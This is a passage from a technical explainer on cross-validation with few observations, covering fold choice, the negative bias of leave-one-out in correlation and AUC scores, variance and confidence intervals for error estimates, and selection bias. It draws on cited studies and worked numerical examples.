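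Variance is still a good reason to prefer five or ten folds for unstable methods such as decision trees, but not for a mean or a least-squares regression with fixed predictors. More computing power does not remove the variance problem, which may be worse in small samples because each observation has more influence.

### What repetition can and cannot remove

A forecaster who chooses fewer folds can use repeated k-fold to reduce the effect of chance. O'Connell and Speiser give an exact formula for independent and identically distributed observations, where R is the number of divisions:

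variance of the average = sampling variance + split noise / R

Averaging the error estimates from 20 random divisions into folds reduces the variance due to the division to a twentieth, but it does not change the variance due to the particular observations.

The ten numbers from the first section show how far the estimate can move when only the division changes. For two folds there are 126 possible divisions, and the error estimate follows a simple formula:

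error estimate = 20.6 + 3d²

Here d is the distance between either fold's mean and the overall mean of 10. If one fold contains 3, 5, 9, 16 and 17, both folds have a mean of 10, so d is zero and the estimate is 20.6. If the five smallest numbers are in one fold and the five largest in the other, the means are 6 and 14. Each fold then predicts the other very poorly, and the estimate is 68.6.

| Folds | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Average over all divisions | Standard deviation between divisions |
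|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.6 | 68.6 | 27.5 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 20.7 | 31.8 | 25.75 | 2.6 |
| 10 (leave-one-out) | 25.4 | 25.4 | 25.4 | 0 |

Two 2-fold estimates from the same ten numbers could therefore differ by a factor of more than three. With five folds, averaging the estimates from 20 divisions would reduce the standard deviation between results from 2.6 to about 0.6, so two forecasters with the same data would report nearly the same error.

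An average over repeated divisions can still be far from the true error. Across many samples of ten values from a normal distribution with variance 20, a single 5-fold estimate has a standard deviation of 10.9. Averaging the estimates from 20 divisions of each sample lowers this only to 10.6. In this case, repetition mostly makes the result reproducible.

Repetition helps more when the model classifies cases. In Martin and Hirschberg's simulations, averaging the estimates from 100 divisions of the data reduced their mean squared error by about 48 per cent with two folds, 27 per cent with five and 9 per cent with ten. Repeated five-fold cross-validation then had a lower root mean squared error than leave-one-out, 7.01 points against 8.05. Repeated two-fold cross-validation was slightly better, at 6.81, but its estimates were still biased upward by more than one point.

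Each repetition has to use a new split, because refitting on the same split cannot remove the error that comes from the choice of that split. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) compares two ways of using 20 fits on simulated data with 100 training cases. One draws a new random split for every fit, while the other keeps a single split and changes only the random settings of the fitting method. Refitting on the single split lowered the variance for a small neural network about as much as doubling the test set would, but did not lower it for ridge regression.

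The spread between divisions also understates the total uncertainty. *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation* reports simulations in which redrawing the folds of one data set gave a much lower variance than generating new outcomes, especially when the folds were small. In the example of ten normal observations, the estimate typically has a standard deviation of about 2.4 across 5-fold divisions of one data set, but 10.9 across data sets.

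O'Connell and Speiser also considered choosing the divisions deliberately, so that every pair of observations shares a fold equally often. This removes the part of the split noise that comes from pairs, but it takes at least k(n-1)/(k-1) fits, which is more than leave-one-out needs. With 30 observations and five folds, the minimum is just over 36 fits, which in complete divisions means at least eight, or 40 fits, compared with 30 for leave-one-out. For a stable model, a forecaster willing to do that much computing might as well use leave-one-out, which has no split noise.

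### Fold sizes for 20, 50 and 200 observations

With 20 observations, each of ten folds contains only two test cases. This does not matter for squared error, because the estimate averages all 20 losses, but it rules out any measure that needs several cases per fold, such as the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. Rare categories cause a similar problem. If only three of the 20 cases are positive, at least two of five folds will contain none, even with stratification.

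The number of fits in the table does not include the final fit to all the data.

| Observations | Folds | Training size | Test cases per fold | Number of fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 16 | 4 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 (leave-one-out) | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| 50 | 5 | 40 | 10 | 5 |
| 50 | 10 | 45 | 5 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 (leave-one-out) | 49 | 1 | 50 |
| 200 | 5 | 160 | 40 | 5 |
| 200 | 10 | 180 | 20 | 10 |
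| 200 | 200 (leave-one-out) | 199 | 1 | 200 |

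## Why can cross-validation make a forecast look worse than no forecast at all?

Holding out a high value lowers the average of the data left for fitting, and holding out a low value raises it. A forecast that stays close to this average is therefore slightly lower when the held-out value is high and slightly higher when it is low. These shifts have little effect on squared error. But correlation measures only whether forecasts rise and fall with the outcomes, so it can be strongly negative for a forecast that is merely uninformative.

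### Why the forecast moves away from the outcome

Tippett (2010) explains the effect with rainfall in *Pitfalls of cross validation*, a lecture on seasonal prediction. The forecast for each year is the average of the other years, which climate scientists call a climatology forecast and treat as having no skill. Leaving out a wet year makes this average drier, and leaving out a dry year makes it wetter.

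Let ȳ be the mean of all n outcomes. Under leave-one-out, the forecast for case j is the mean of the other n-1 outcomes:

forecast for case j = (nȳ - yⱼ)/(n-1) = ȳ - (yⱼ - ȳ)/(n-1)

Only yⱼ differs from case to case, so the forecasts fall in a straight line as the outcome rises, and their correlation with the outcomes is exactly -1. For the ten numbers from the first section, the forecast is 10.8 for the lowest number, 3, and 9.2 for the highest, 17. The forecasts span less than 2 units and the outcomes span 14, but correlation does not depend on this difference in scale.

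The formula also gives the error:

yⱼ - forecast for case j = (n/(n-1)) × (yⱼ - ȳ)

The average squared error is therefore (n/(n-1))² times the average squared distance from the full-sample mean. It is 23 per cent higher for the ten numbers (25.4 against 20.6) and 7 per cent higher with 30 observations.

Many forecasters report this comparison as a skill score, often called R²:

skill = 1 - (cross-validated squared error)/(squared error around the full-sample mean)

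A climatology forecast from 30 years of data then has a skill of -0.07, so it appears to do worse than climatology.

The comparison is unfair because the full-sample mean already includes the held-out outcome. The squared error around that mean is a fitting error, so it understates the error on new cases. For 30 independent observations, the mean's expected error on new cases is 31/29 times its average fitting error, or 6.9 per cent higher. Leave-one-out gives almost exactly this higher figure, so its error estimate is not at fault. A fairer benchmark is the mean of each training set. Against that benchmark, a forecast without predictors has a skill of exactly zero.

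A correlation of -1 between the held-out value and the training mean is compatible with independent observations, because it describes cases within one data set, measured around that data set's own mean. Across data sets, the two tend to be high or low together, because both reflect the data set's overall level. For observations with variance σ², this contributes a covariance of σ²/n, which cancels the -σ²/n from the negative correlation within each data set. The error estimate is therefore still unbiased for the expected error with training sets of size m. The bias from using smaller training sets comes from the slope of the learning curve.

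### Larger folds weaken the correlation

With k folds of equal size, the same algebra gives

training mean = ȳ - (fold mean - ȳ)/(k-1)

*Predictive Performance Test based on the Exhaustive Nested Cross-Validation for High-dimensional data* (2024) derives the general version, in which the ratio of held-out to training cases replaces 1/(k-1). The fold means and training means still have a correlation of -1. The correlation between forecasts and individual outcomes is weaker, because all the cases in a fold get the same forecast but have different outcomes.

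Van Loon, Fokkema and colleagues (2018), in *Stacked Penalized Logistic Regression for Selecting Views in Multi-View Learning*, proved that this correlation is negative for any number of folds. For equal folds, their formula is equivalent to

correlation = -(standard deviation of the fold means)/(standard deviation of the outcomes)

The five folds in the first section have means of 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14, so the correlation is -0.62. Over all random divisions, the square of the correlation averages (k-1)/(n-1). The table uses the square root of this average as the typical correlation for 30 observations.

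| Folds | Cases per fold | Typical correlation | Squared error above that of the full-sample mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | -0.19 | 10.3% |
| 3 | 10 | -0.26 | 8.6% |
| 5 | 6 | -0.37 | 7.8% |
| 10 | 3 | -0.56 | 7.3% |
| 30 (leave-one-out) | 1 | -1 | 7.0% |

Even with five folds, a forecast with no information would typically have a correlation of about -0.37. Using fewer folds brings the correlation closer to zero but raises the squared error, because each mean comes from fewer observations. Tippett shows the same trade-off for a 30-year record by leaving out up to 15 years at a time and forecasting only the middle one.

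### Seasonal climate forecasts

The problem is serious in climate prediction, where predictors are often weak. In *A Degeneracy in Cross-Validated Skill in Regression-Based Forecasts*, Barnston and van den Dool (1993) investigated why regressions sometimes had highly negative skill scores under cross-validation. Using randomised and specially designed data, they found that the effect becomes important when nearly all the data are used for fitting, leaving very few cases to forecast, and the relation in the full sample is too weak to be statistically significant.

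With one predictor and 30 years of data, a correlation must reach about 0.36 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. If every observation has about the same leverage, the leave-one-out correlation is negative when the full-sample correlation is below roughly √(2/n), which is 0.26 for 30 years. A predictor with a full-sample correlation of 0.2 would then appear to have negative skill, even if the relation were real.

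Correlation makes a small negative bias look much larger. The same happens when forecasters stretch the forecasts to a wider range, sort them into categories and count how many are correct. With just two categories, "above 10" and "below 10", leave-one-out puts all ten numbers from the first section in the wrong one. The coin-flip example, in which five heads and five tails gave an estimated error of 100 per cent, has the same cause.

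Barnston and van den Dool list two partial remedies, which are to leave out more than a very small part of the sample each time, or to redefine the total available sample within one cross-validation exercise. They also list three that remove the effect more completely:

- Reduce the size of negative correlations in proportion to how much the forecasts vary.
- Treat negative correlations as zero.
- Use another measure, such as root mean squared error.

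Multiplying the correlation by the ratio of forecast variation to outcome variation addresses the cause of the exaggeration. For a climatology forecast based on 30 years of data, that ratio is 1/29, so a correlation of -1 would become about -0.03. Treating negative correlations as zero is simpler but can mislead when a forecaster averages over many stations. Even if no station has real skill, some will have positive correlations by chance, so the average will be positive. Barnston and van den Dool still consider cross-validation a valid way to estimate skill if the results are treated appropriately.

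Another option is to measure how negative the score would be if there were no real relation between predictor and outcome. *The perils of leave-one-out crossvalidation for individual difference analyses* (2012), a blog post about brain imaging, does this for a study that used brain responses to predict weight gain. The correlation in the full sample was 0.37. The table compares the cross-validated correlation with those from 500 random shuffles of the outcomes. Balanced folds are folds with similar distributions of both the predictor and the outcome.

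| Method | Real outcomes | Average after shuffling | 95th percentile after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.18 | -0.28 | 0.15 |
| Four folds | 0.18 | -0.15 | 0.16 |
| Four balanced folds | 0.19 | -0.07 | 0.21 |

With leave-one-out, a useless predictor usually scores below zero, so zero is the wrong point of comparison. Shuffling corrects for that, but here it does not settle whether the brain response predicts weight gain. The real correlation exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffled correlations with leave-one-out and ordinary folds, but not with balanced folds. Shuffling also takes a lot of computing, since 500 shuffles of 30 observations with leave-one-out require 15,000 fits, or about four hours at one second per fit.

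Researchers in different fields have rediscovered the effect several times. Almost 30 years after Barnston and van den Dool's paper, *Predictive Data Calibration for Linear Correlation Significance Testing* (2022) describes it as a problem that people had discussed in online forums but, as far as its authors knew, never in a publication.

### Forecasting events: the AUC

When a model predicts the probability of an event, such as a flood, forecasters often score it by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of floods that would trigger a warning against the share of non-floods that would trigger a false alarm, as the probability needed for a warning is lowered. The area under it equals the C statistic, which here compares the predicted probability for each flood with that for each non-flood. An AUC of 1 means that every flood got a higher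 probability than every non-flood, 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0 means that every pair is in the wrong order.

Suppose that four of ten seasons had floods, and the forecaster always predicts the share of floods in the training data. Under leave-one-out, the forecast is 3/9 for each season with a flood and 4/9 for each season without one. Every season with a flood therefore gets a lower forecast than every season without one, and the AUC is 0. Changing the sign of each forecast reverses the ranking and gives an AUC of 1, although the forecaster still uses no predictors of floods.

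Austin, Pe'er and Korem used this reversed forecast as a dummy predictor in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2025, first posted in 2024). They call the negative link between training and held-out averages distributional bias. The dummy predictor had an AUC of 1 under leave-one-out, whatever the data. In simulations with 250 to 300 cases, its AUC still averaged 0.55 when they left out 100 cases at a time.

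They then tested ordinary models on random data, where an unbiased AUC estimate would average 0.5. Logistic regression, a standard model for probabilities, averaged 0.23 under leave-one-out. Random forests, which average many decision trees, and a rule based on the five nearest neighbours both averaged 0.48. Logistic regression scored lowest because its forecasts stayed closest to the share of events in the training data.

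Parker, Günter and Bedo found the same problem in studies that predict disease from gene activity (*Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, 2007). Their simulations produced AUCs below 0.3 on random data even with 10-fold cross-validation. The bias was smaller when the predictors carried more information, because the forecasts then depended less on the share of each category in the training data.

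Both groups correct the problem by removing a few training cases so that every training set has the same mix of categories. For leave-one-out with two categories, both hold out one case and also remove a random training case from the other category. In the flood example, every training set then has three floods and five non-floods, so the forecast is always 3/8. All pairs of a flood and a non-flood are tied, which gives an AUC of 0.5.

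Austin and colleagues compared this rebalanced leave-one-out with the ordinary version on 49 public data sets, using 50 cases from each. The median AUC of logistic regression rose from 0.74 to 0.81. Several data sets had an AUC of 0 under ordinary leave-one-out, but none was below 0.4 after rebalancing. Nobody knows the true AUC for these data, so the higher scores alone do not prove that rebalancing is more accurate. The tests on random data are stronger evidence because the correct average there is known to be 0.5, and the rebalanced results were close to it.

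The effect was much smaller for four published medical models. For example, the AUC rose from 0.692 to 0.697 for predicting preterm birth and from 0.817 to 0.833 for predicting side effects of a cancer treatment. A forecaster with a strong model would probably gain little from rebalancing.

### How the effect can change the choice of model

The negative link can also lead a forecaster to choose too weak a penalty. Its effect is greatest when forecasts stay close to the training average, as they do under a strong penalty. On random data, Austin and colleagues found an AUC of 0 for logistic regression with strong penalties and 0.48 with the weakest. On the cancer treatment data, ordinary leave-one-out also led to a much weaker penalty than the rebalanced version did. When the score is squared error, smaller training sets tend to have the opposite effect and lead to too strong a penalty.

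Choosing the penalty by a separate cross-validation within each training set does not solve the problem. Austin and colleagues tried this on random data and still found AUCs below 0.5 whenever the outer procedure was ordinary leave-one-out.

Van Loon and colleagues describe a more extreme failure in stacking, a method that combines several models by regressing the outcomes on their cross-validated forecasts. If one of the models always predicts the training mean, rearranging the leave-one-out formula gives

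yⱼ = nȳ - (n-1) × forecast for case j

The regression can therefore reproduce every outcome perfectly by giving the useless model a weight of -(n-1). With 30 observations, that weight is -29, and a second model with real predictive value gets a weight of zero. Requiring all weights to be zero or positive prevents this.

### What the remedies cost with 30 observations

With 30 seasons, nine of which had floods, rebalanced leave-one-out always trains on eight floods and 20 non-floods, one observation fewer than ordinary leave-one-out. This loss is small, although losing a flood matters more when there are only three or four. The result also depends on which cases the forecaster removes, so it may be worth repeating with different removals.

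Stratified folds don't require removing extra cases, but they remove the bias fully only when every fold has the same share of events. In tests by Austin and colleagues with five cases per fold, the AUC on random data averaged 0.50 when events made up 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of cases. It averaged below 0.45 at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent, shares that a fold of five cannot match exactly. Nine floods and 21 non-floods can be split evenly into at most three folds, which leaves each model only 20 training cases. Approximate stratification allows more folds but leaves some of the bias.

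Rescaling the forecasts afterwards requires no extra data, but it can create false skill. Suppose a model always predicts a flood probability of zero. In the ten-season example, subtracting the share of floods in the training data gives -3/9 for flood seasons and -4/9 for the others, so a useless model gets a perfect AUC. Austin and colleagues found this kind of inflation with nearest-neighbour rules and advise against rescaling.

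Another way to avoid the bias is to calculate the AUC separately within each fold and average the results. All cases in a fold are forecast from the same training data, so differences between training sets can't affect their ranking. Parker and colleagues recommend this for small data sets, but the method uses few comparisons. Nine floods and 21 non-floods form 189 pairs, but only about 33 of these are within a single fold when there are five folds, and about 13 when there are ten. With ten random folds of three cases each, about a third of the folds would contain no flood. Leave-one-out has no pairs to compare, because each fold holds a single case.

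Leave-pair-out cross-validation holds out one flood season and one non-flood season at a time, fits the model to the other 28 seasons and checks which of the two has the higher predicted flood probability. Repeating this for every such pair takes 189 fits here, or about three minutes at one second each. Smith and colleagues found that leave-one-out gave biased C statistics on both of their clinical data sets, while leave-pair-out did not.

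Calculating R² separately within each fold can lower it. In *Figuring Out Figure 1*, Simmons (2026) examined a psychology experiment in which 113 people gave ratings on a nine-point scale. A regression on a single treatment variable had an average R² of -0.88 with ten folds and 0.03 with three. One of the ten folds had an R² of -8.08. The 11 people in that fold all gave ratings of at least 7 and averaged 8.73, whereas the training mean was 6.91.

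The usual R² compares the model with the mean of the held-out outcomes, which no forecaster could know in advance. In a small fold, every outcome can be very close to that mean, so even small errors can make R² negative. Simmons reanalysed 15 samples from the same project and found that the lowest R² rose from -0.88 to -0.15 when all held-out predictions were scored together. The typical errors on new cases were almost the same as on the fitting data, so the models were not badly overfitted.

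Rebalancing the training data for a numerical outcome would bring back much of the bias that cross-validation is meant to remove. Austin and colleagues adapt their method to regression by removing one more training observation, chosen so that the training mean moves as close as possible to the full-sample mean without passing it. For the ten numbers, this reduces the leave-one-out squared error from 25.4 to 21.0, close to the fitting error of 20.6, which is too low on average. The correlation is still negative, at -0.56, because the training mean still shifts slightly in the opposite direction to the held-out outcome.

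Balanced folds have the same drawback. If every fold had the same mean, every training mean would equal the full-sample mean, and the error estimate for a climatology forecast would be no higher than its fitting error. Austin and colleagues say that rebalancing cannot inflate performance, but this claim seems too strong for squared error.

For numerical forecasts, the simplest solution is to use ordinary folds and squared error, with the training mean as the benchmark:

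skill = 1 - (model's cross-validated squared error)/(training mean's cross-validated squared error)

Both errors should come from the same folds, with all n losses averaged before taking the ratio. This needs no extra observations and almost no extra computing, and it works with leave-one-out. The same score also works for event probabilities if floods are coded as 1 and non-floods as 0, and the benchmark is the share of floods in the training data. Unlike AUC, it penalises probabilities that are too high or too low overall, so a forecaster who only needs to rank seasons by risk may still prefer rebalanced leave-one-out or leave-pair-out.

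## How uncertain is the estimate when data are few?

With 40 cases and an estimated accuracy of 70 per cent, the true accuracy probably lies between the mid-fifties and the mid-eighties. Even that range may be too narrow, because the usual standard error is calculated as if the held-out losses were independent. Better methods require extra assumptions or many more model fits.

### The limit set by the number of cases

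The standard error of an estimate is its standard deviation across data sets. If a yes-or-no forecast is right 70 per cent of the time, the share of right forecasts in n independent cases has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/n). For 40 cases this is 7.2 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range constructed to contain the true value in 95 per cent of data sets. It extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so for an estimate of 70 per cent it runs from 56 to 84 per cent. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take 525 cases.

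Changing k does not help much, because every version of k-fold tests the same 40 cases once each. The correlations between the losses on these cases are usually positive or close to zero, so 7.2 points is roughly the lowest uncertainty a forecaster can expect.

### Why the usual standard error can be too small

Forecasters usually calculate the standard error in one of two ways:

- the standard deviation of the n losses, divided by √n
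- the standard deviation of the k fold averages, divided by √k

For the ten numbers in five folds, the first method estimates the standard deviation of the cross-validation estimate as 7.4 and the second as 4.0. Over many samples of ten from a normal distribution with variance 20, the standard deviation is 10.9. Some of this gap is chance, since a spread calculated from the averages of only five folds is imprecise. But both methods also underestimate the variance on average, giving means of 99.4 and 98.6 when the true variance is 118.1.

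The shortfall equals the average covariance between two losses, or between two fold averages. When losses tend to rise and fall together, their average varies more from one data set to the next, but they differ less from each other within a data set. A forecaster who looks only at the differences within one data set therefore misses the common movement.

The errors move together because the data are reused for training. O'Connell and Speiser show that, in large samples, the usual standard error leaves (B + 2C)/n out of the variance, where B and C are the training terms from their variance formula. Both terms are zero for a least-squares regression scored by squared error. When they are not zero, the omitted amount can be positive or negative, so the usual standard error is sometimes too large.

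### Why no unbiased estimate of the variance exists

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula based on the losses from one run gives the right variance on average for every distribution. Let v be the variance of one loss, w the covariance of two losses in the same fold, and b the covariance of two losses in different folds. Then

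variance of the estimate = [v + (n/k - 1) × w + (n - n/k) × b] / n

For 40 cases in five folds, this is (v + 7w + 32b)/40. The proof shows that a forecaster cannot estimate this combination without bias:

1. The variance contains only v, w and b, so an estimator that works for every distribution can use only squares of losses and products of two losses. Other terms would bring in quantities that the variance does not contain.
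2. This leaves three averages to work with: the squared losses, the products within folds and the products between folds. If μ is the expected loss, their expected values are v + μ², w + μ² and b + μ².
3. To get v, w and b in the right proportions, the forecaster must give these averages weights of 1/40, 7/40 and 32/40.
4. These weights add up to 1, so the result is too high by μ². Removing μ² would require weights that add up to 0, which is impossible if they also have to satisfy step 3.

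If the forecaster knew that the losses were independent, w and b would be zero and the last two weights could be chosen freely to cancel μ², as in the ordinary variance formula. When the losses are dependent, one run gives only a single value of their average, which is not enough to show how much that average varies. Bengio and Grandvalet point out that dividing the same data into folds again does not give an independent second value. Assuming that the losses are normally distributed does not solve the problem either.

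The size of the bias depends on the data and the model. Bengio and Grandvalet simulated 10-fold cross-validation of a least-squares regression with 30 predictors. The covariance between folds contributed a lot to the variance in small samples but little in large ones. But when 5 per cent of the cases came from a distribution with 100 times the usual variance, this covariance contributed about as much as v, even with 20 training observations per predictor. Ignoring the covariances can then produce an error as large as the variance.

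The theorem does not rule out an estimator with little bias in a particular case, and it does not apply to methods that fit the model additional times or rely on assumptions about the covariances.

### A correction for random splits

Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, took the second route, for estimates that average the results of S independent random splits. With m observations in each training set, their corrected variance is

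corrected variance = (1/S + (n-m)/m) × s²

where s² is the variance of the S split results around their mean. The uncorrected version has only the 1/S, so it approaches zero as the forecaster adds splits, although the amount of data stays the same.

The extra term comes from assuming that the results of any two splits have a correlation of (n-m)/n, the share of the data held out. The assumed value is the probability that a case tested in one split is also tested in another. If the correlation is r, the variance of the average is (1/S + r/(1-r)) times the expected value of s², and setting r to (n-m)/n gives the formula.

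The table compares the average variance estimates with the true variance for the mean of ten normal observations with variance 20. Each split or fold holds out two observations.

| Procedure | Uncorrected | Corrected | True variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 random splits | 80 | 180 | 192.5 |
| 100 random splits | 4 | 104 | 116.5 |
| 5 folds | 98.6 | 221.8 | 118.1 |

The correction works well for random splits but nearly doubles the variance estimate for k-fold, where no case is tested twice and the fold results are almost uncorrelated. A forecaster should therefore not apply it to an ordinary k-fold run.

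O'Connell and Speiser worked out when the correction is exact in the leading term of the variance. This requires

2m × C = (n - 2m) × B

With 80/20 splits, the corrected variance is accurate only if C equals -0.375 × B. The condition also holds when both terms are zero. Otherwise, the corrected variance can be too high or too low. With 80/20 splits, for example, it is too low if C is zero or positive.

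### Intervals from nested cross-validation

An interval can also be for either the expected error over training sets or the error of the fitted model. Bates and colleagues proved that, for least squares, cross-validation tracks the expected error more closely than it tracks the fitted model's error. They found the same tendency in simulations of logistic regression, though there the estimate had a small correlation with the fitted model's error. For the mean of ten normal observations, the choice of target makes little difference. The 5-fold estimate typically misses the expected error at size n by 10.9 and the error of the fitted model by 11.2.

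The ordinary interval can be much too narrow for either target. One simulation fitted a penalised logistic regression to 90 cases with 1,000 predictors, only four of which affected the outcome. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10 per cent of the time missed it 31 per cent of the time. The usual variance estimate was too small by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

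Bates and colleagues therefore developed nested cross-validation, which measures how far cross-validation estimates fall from the truth on parts of the data:

1. Divide the data into k folds at random and set one fold aside.
2. Run ordinary cross-validation on the other k-1 folds, holding out each in turn. The average loss is the inner estimate.
3. Fit the model to all k-1 of these folds and calculate its losses on the fold set aside in step 1. Their average is the outer result.
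4. Record the squared difference between the inner estimate and the outer result. Also record the variance of the outer losses divided by their number, which measures the noise in the outer result.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 with every fold set aside in turn, and then with many new random divisions. Bates and colleagues used 200 divisions.
6. Subtract the average noise from the average squared difference. This gives the mean squared error of the inner estimates.
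7. Multiply by (k-1)/k, because the inner estimates used only that share of the data, and take the square root. If the result is below the usual standard error or above √k times it, replace it with the nearer limit.
8. Average all the inner losses and subtract an estimate of the bias from the smaller training sets. For a 90 per cent interval, go 1.645 times the result of step 7 in each direction.

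The subtraction in step 6 works because neither the inner estimate nor the model being tested uses data from the outer fold. The error measured on that fold therefore equals the model's true error plus independent noise, and the size of this noise can be estimated from the fold's losses. The resulting intervals are for the error of the fitted model. Bates and colleagues chose this error because they could estimate the mean squared error for it, not because cross-validation estimates it best.

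The table shows how often 90 per cent intervals missed the error of the fitted model. The first four rows come from simulations. For the other rows, Bates and colleagues drew small samples from large data sets on crime rates in US communities and on crops in Manitoba, and used the remaining cases to measure the true error.

| Data | Cases | Ordinary intervals that missed | Nested intervals that missed | Nested width relative to ordinary |
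|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two categories, 20 predictors | 100 | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| Two categories, 1,000 predictors | 90 | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
| Numerical outcome, 500 predictors | 50 | 22% | 12% | 1.27 |
| Numerical outcome, 500 predictors | 100 | 27% | 5% | 1.89 |
| Crime rates | 50 | 24% | 14% | 2.82 |
| Crime rates | 100 | 17% | 9% | 1.46 |
| Corn or oats | 50 | 14% | 8% | 1.21 |
| Corn or oats | 100 | 12% | 9% | 1.52 |

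Nested intervals missed the true error less often in every row, but with 50 cases they could still miss it noticeably more than 10 per cent of the time. For the crime data, most misses were in the more dangerous direction, with the true error above the interval. Holding out a single fifth of the data did even worse on the 50-case samples, missing about a third of the time, because it left only ten cases for testing.

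Most of these examples have many predictors relative to the number of cases, which makes the ordinary interval look worse than it would for a simple model. Bates and colleagues expect the interval to be more accurate with more cases per predictor and with stronger penalties. For least squares with ten cases per predictor, it missed the true error about 15 per cent of the time instead of the intended 10.

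Nested cross-validation took about 1,000 times as many fits as ordinary cross-validation. With ten folds, that is roughly 10,000 fits, or nearly three hours at one second each. This is practical for a simple model on a short record, but not for a model that takes a minute to fit.

### How the interval methods compare

Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, compared 13 methods on 19 data sources, 18 of them simulated. They drew 500 data sets of 100 to 10,000 observations each for most combinations of source, sample size and model.

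With 100 and 500 observations, the intervals from nested cross-validation covered the true error about as often as they should and were only slightly too wide. The intervals from the conservative-Z method, also by Nadeau and Bengio, had about the right coverage too. This method repeatedly divides the data into two halves, calculates an error estimate from random splits within each half, and uses the difference between the two estimates to estimate the variance. The variance estimate tends to be too high because each half contains only n/2 observations.

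The ordinary interval did noticeably worse on small samples when the forecaster used leave-one-out. Intervals from a single 90/10 split had good coverage but were much wider than those from cross-validation. Bates and colleagues, whose samples on real data were smaller, found less favourable results for a single split.

Every method did very badly on some data with extreme outliers, heavy tails or highly correlated predictors. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues left three such data sources out of their main comparison. When they limited the influence of extreme errors on the loss, coverage on these three improved considerably. Rainfall totals and flood damages often have extreme values too, so any interval for the mean squared error of their forecasts may be unreliable, especially with fewer than 100 observations, the minimum in this benchmark.

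### Comparing two models on the same cases

A forecaster comparing two models should subtract their losses case by case and calculate the standard error of the differences. Some cases are hard for both models, and subtraction removes this shared difficulty. Both models must use the same folds, so that each pair of losses comes from models trained on the same data.

With the ten numbers in five folds, the estimated error was 25.1 for the mean and 27.9 for the median. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the difference of 2.8 has a standard error of 10.9. Subtracting the mean's error from the median's for each number gives 8.25, 2.25, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2.75, -7.25, 7 and 15, and the standard error of the average difference is only 1.9. The mean is still not clearly better, since the difference is only about 1.5 standard errors, but the comparison is far more precise than either error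 estimate.

When forecasts are either right or wrong, only the cases that exactly one model gets right help compare two models. If the models are equally good, each such case is equally likely to favour either one. The table shows how large the difference between the models must be, out of 40 cases, to occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time.

| Cases where only one model is right | Split needed | Difference in accuracy |
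|---|---|---|
| 5 | None is enough | |
| 6 | 6–0 | 15 points |
| 8 | 8–0 | 20 points |
| 12 | 10–2 | 20 points |
| 16 | 13–3 | 25 points |

With 40 cases, this test cannot establish a difference in accuracy of less than 15 percentage points. If one model is right 70 per cent of the time and the other 75 per cent, the expected difference is only two cases.

Squared errors contain more information, particularly when the two models make similar forecasts. If the models' errors are normal with mean zero, equal variance and correlation r, the difference in mean squared error over n cases has a standard error of 2√((1-r²)/n) times the mean squared error. With 40 cases, a difference must exceed 62 per cent of the mean squared error to be significant at the 5 per cent level when r is zero, 27 per cent when r is 0.9 and 19 per cent when r is 0.95.

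These thresholds assume that the paired differences are independent, which is only approximately true in cross-validation. Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem also applies to paired differences, so their variance has no universally unbiased estimate either. A forecaster using random splits can apply Nadeau and Bengio's correction to the difference between the models in each split. Bates and colleagues expect that nested cross-validation could also be extended to differences between models, but they did not develop the extension.

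## What happens to the estimate when the same folds are used to choose the model?

The chosen model's error estimate is usually too low, because every estimate contains some luck and the model with the lowest estimate tends to be a lucky one. The problem is worse when the forecaster uses all the data to select predictors before making the folds, because cross-validation can then show strong skill for predictors that are random numbers. The forecaster can avoid both problems by treating every choice as part of the fitting and repeating it inside each fold.

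### How far the winner's estimate falls below the truth

Suppose a forecaster compares 20 equally good models whose error estimates are independent and normally distributed around the true error with standard deviation d. The lowest estimate is then 1.87d below the true error on average.

In practice the estimates are correlated, because the forecaster tests every model on the same cases. If each pair has correlation r, the average shortfall is multiplied by √(1-r). Shared luck moves every estimate equally, so it does not affect which model is chosen. The table gives the shortfall in units of d.

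| Models compared | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.32 | 0.59 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 1.94 | 0.87 |

The bias is largest in small samples because d is larger. If 20 useless models of a yes-or-no event are each right half the time, d is 7.9 percentage points with 40 cases. The best model will appear to be right about 65 per cent of the time if the estimates are independent, and 55 per cent if their correlation is 0.9. With 400 cases, these figures fall to 55 and 51 per cent. For squared error with 30 independent, normally distributed forecast errors, d is about 26 per cent of the mean squared error, so the estimate for the best of 20 similar models (r = 0.9) would be about 15 per cent too low.

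Selection biases the estimate most when the models are equally good. If one model is better than the rest by several times d, it is nearly always chosen, and the selection hardly biases its estimate. With few data, however, real differences between sensible models are rarely that large.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured this effect using artificial data sets of 40 cases, 20 in each of two categories. Each case had 6,000 random measurements unrelated to its category, so the true error rate of any rule was 50 per cent. For each of two classification methods, they tried many settings and recorded the lowest cross-validated error. It averaged 37.8 per cent for shrunken centroids, which assigns a case to the category with the most similar average measurements, and 41.7 per cent for a support vector machine. They selected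 measurements only inside the folds, so the estimates were too low only because the same folds were used to choose the settings.

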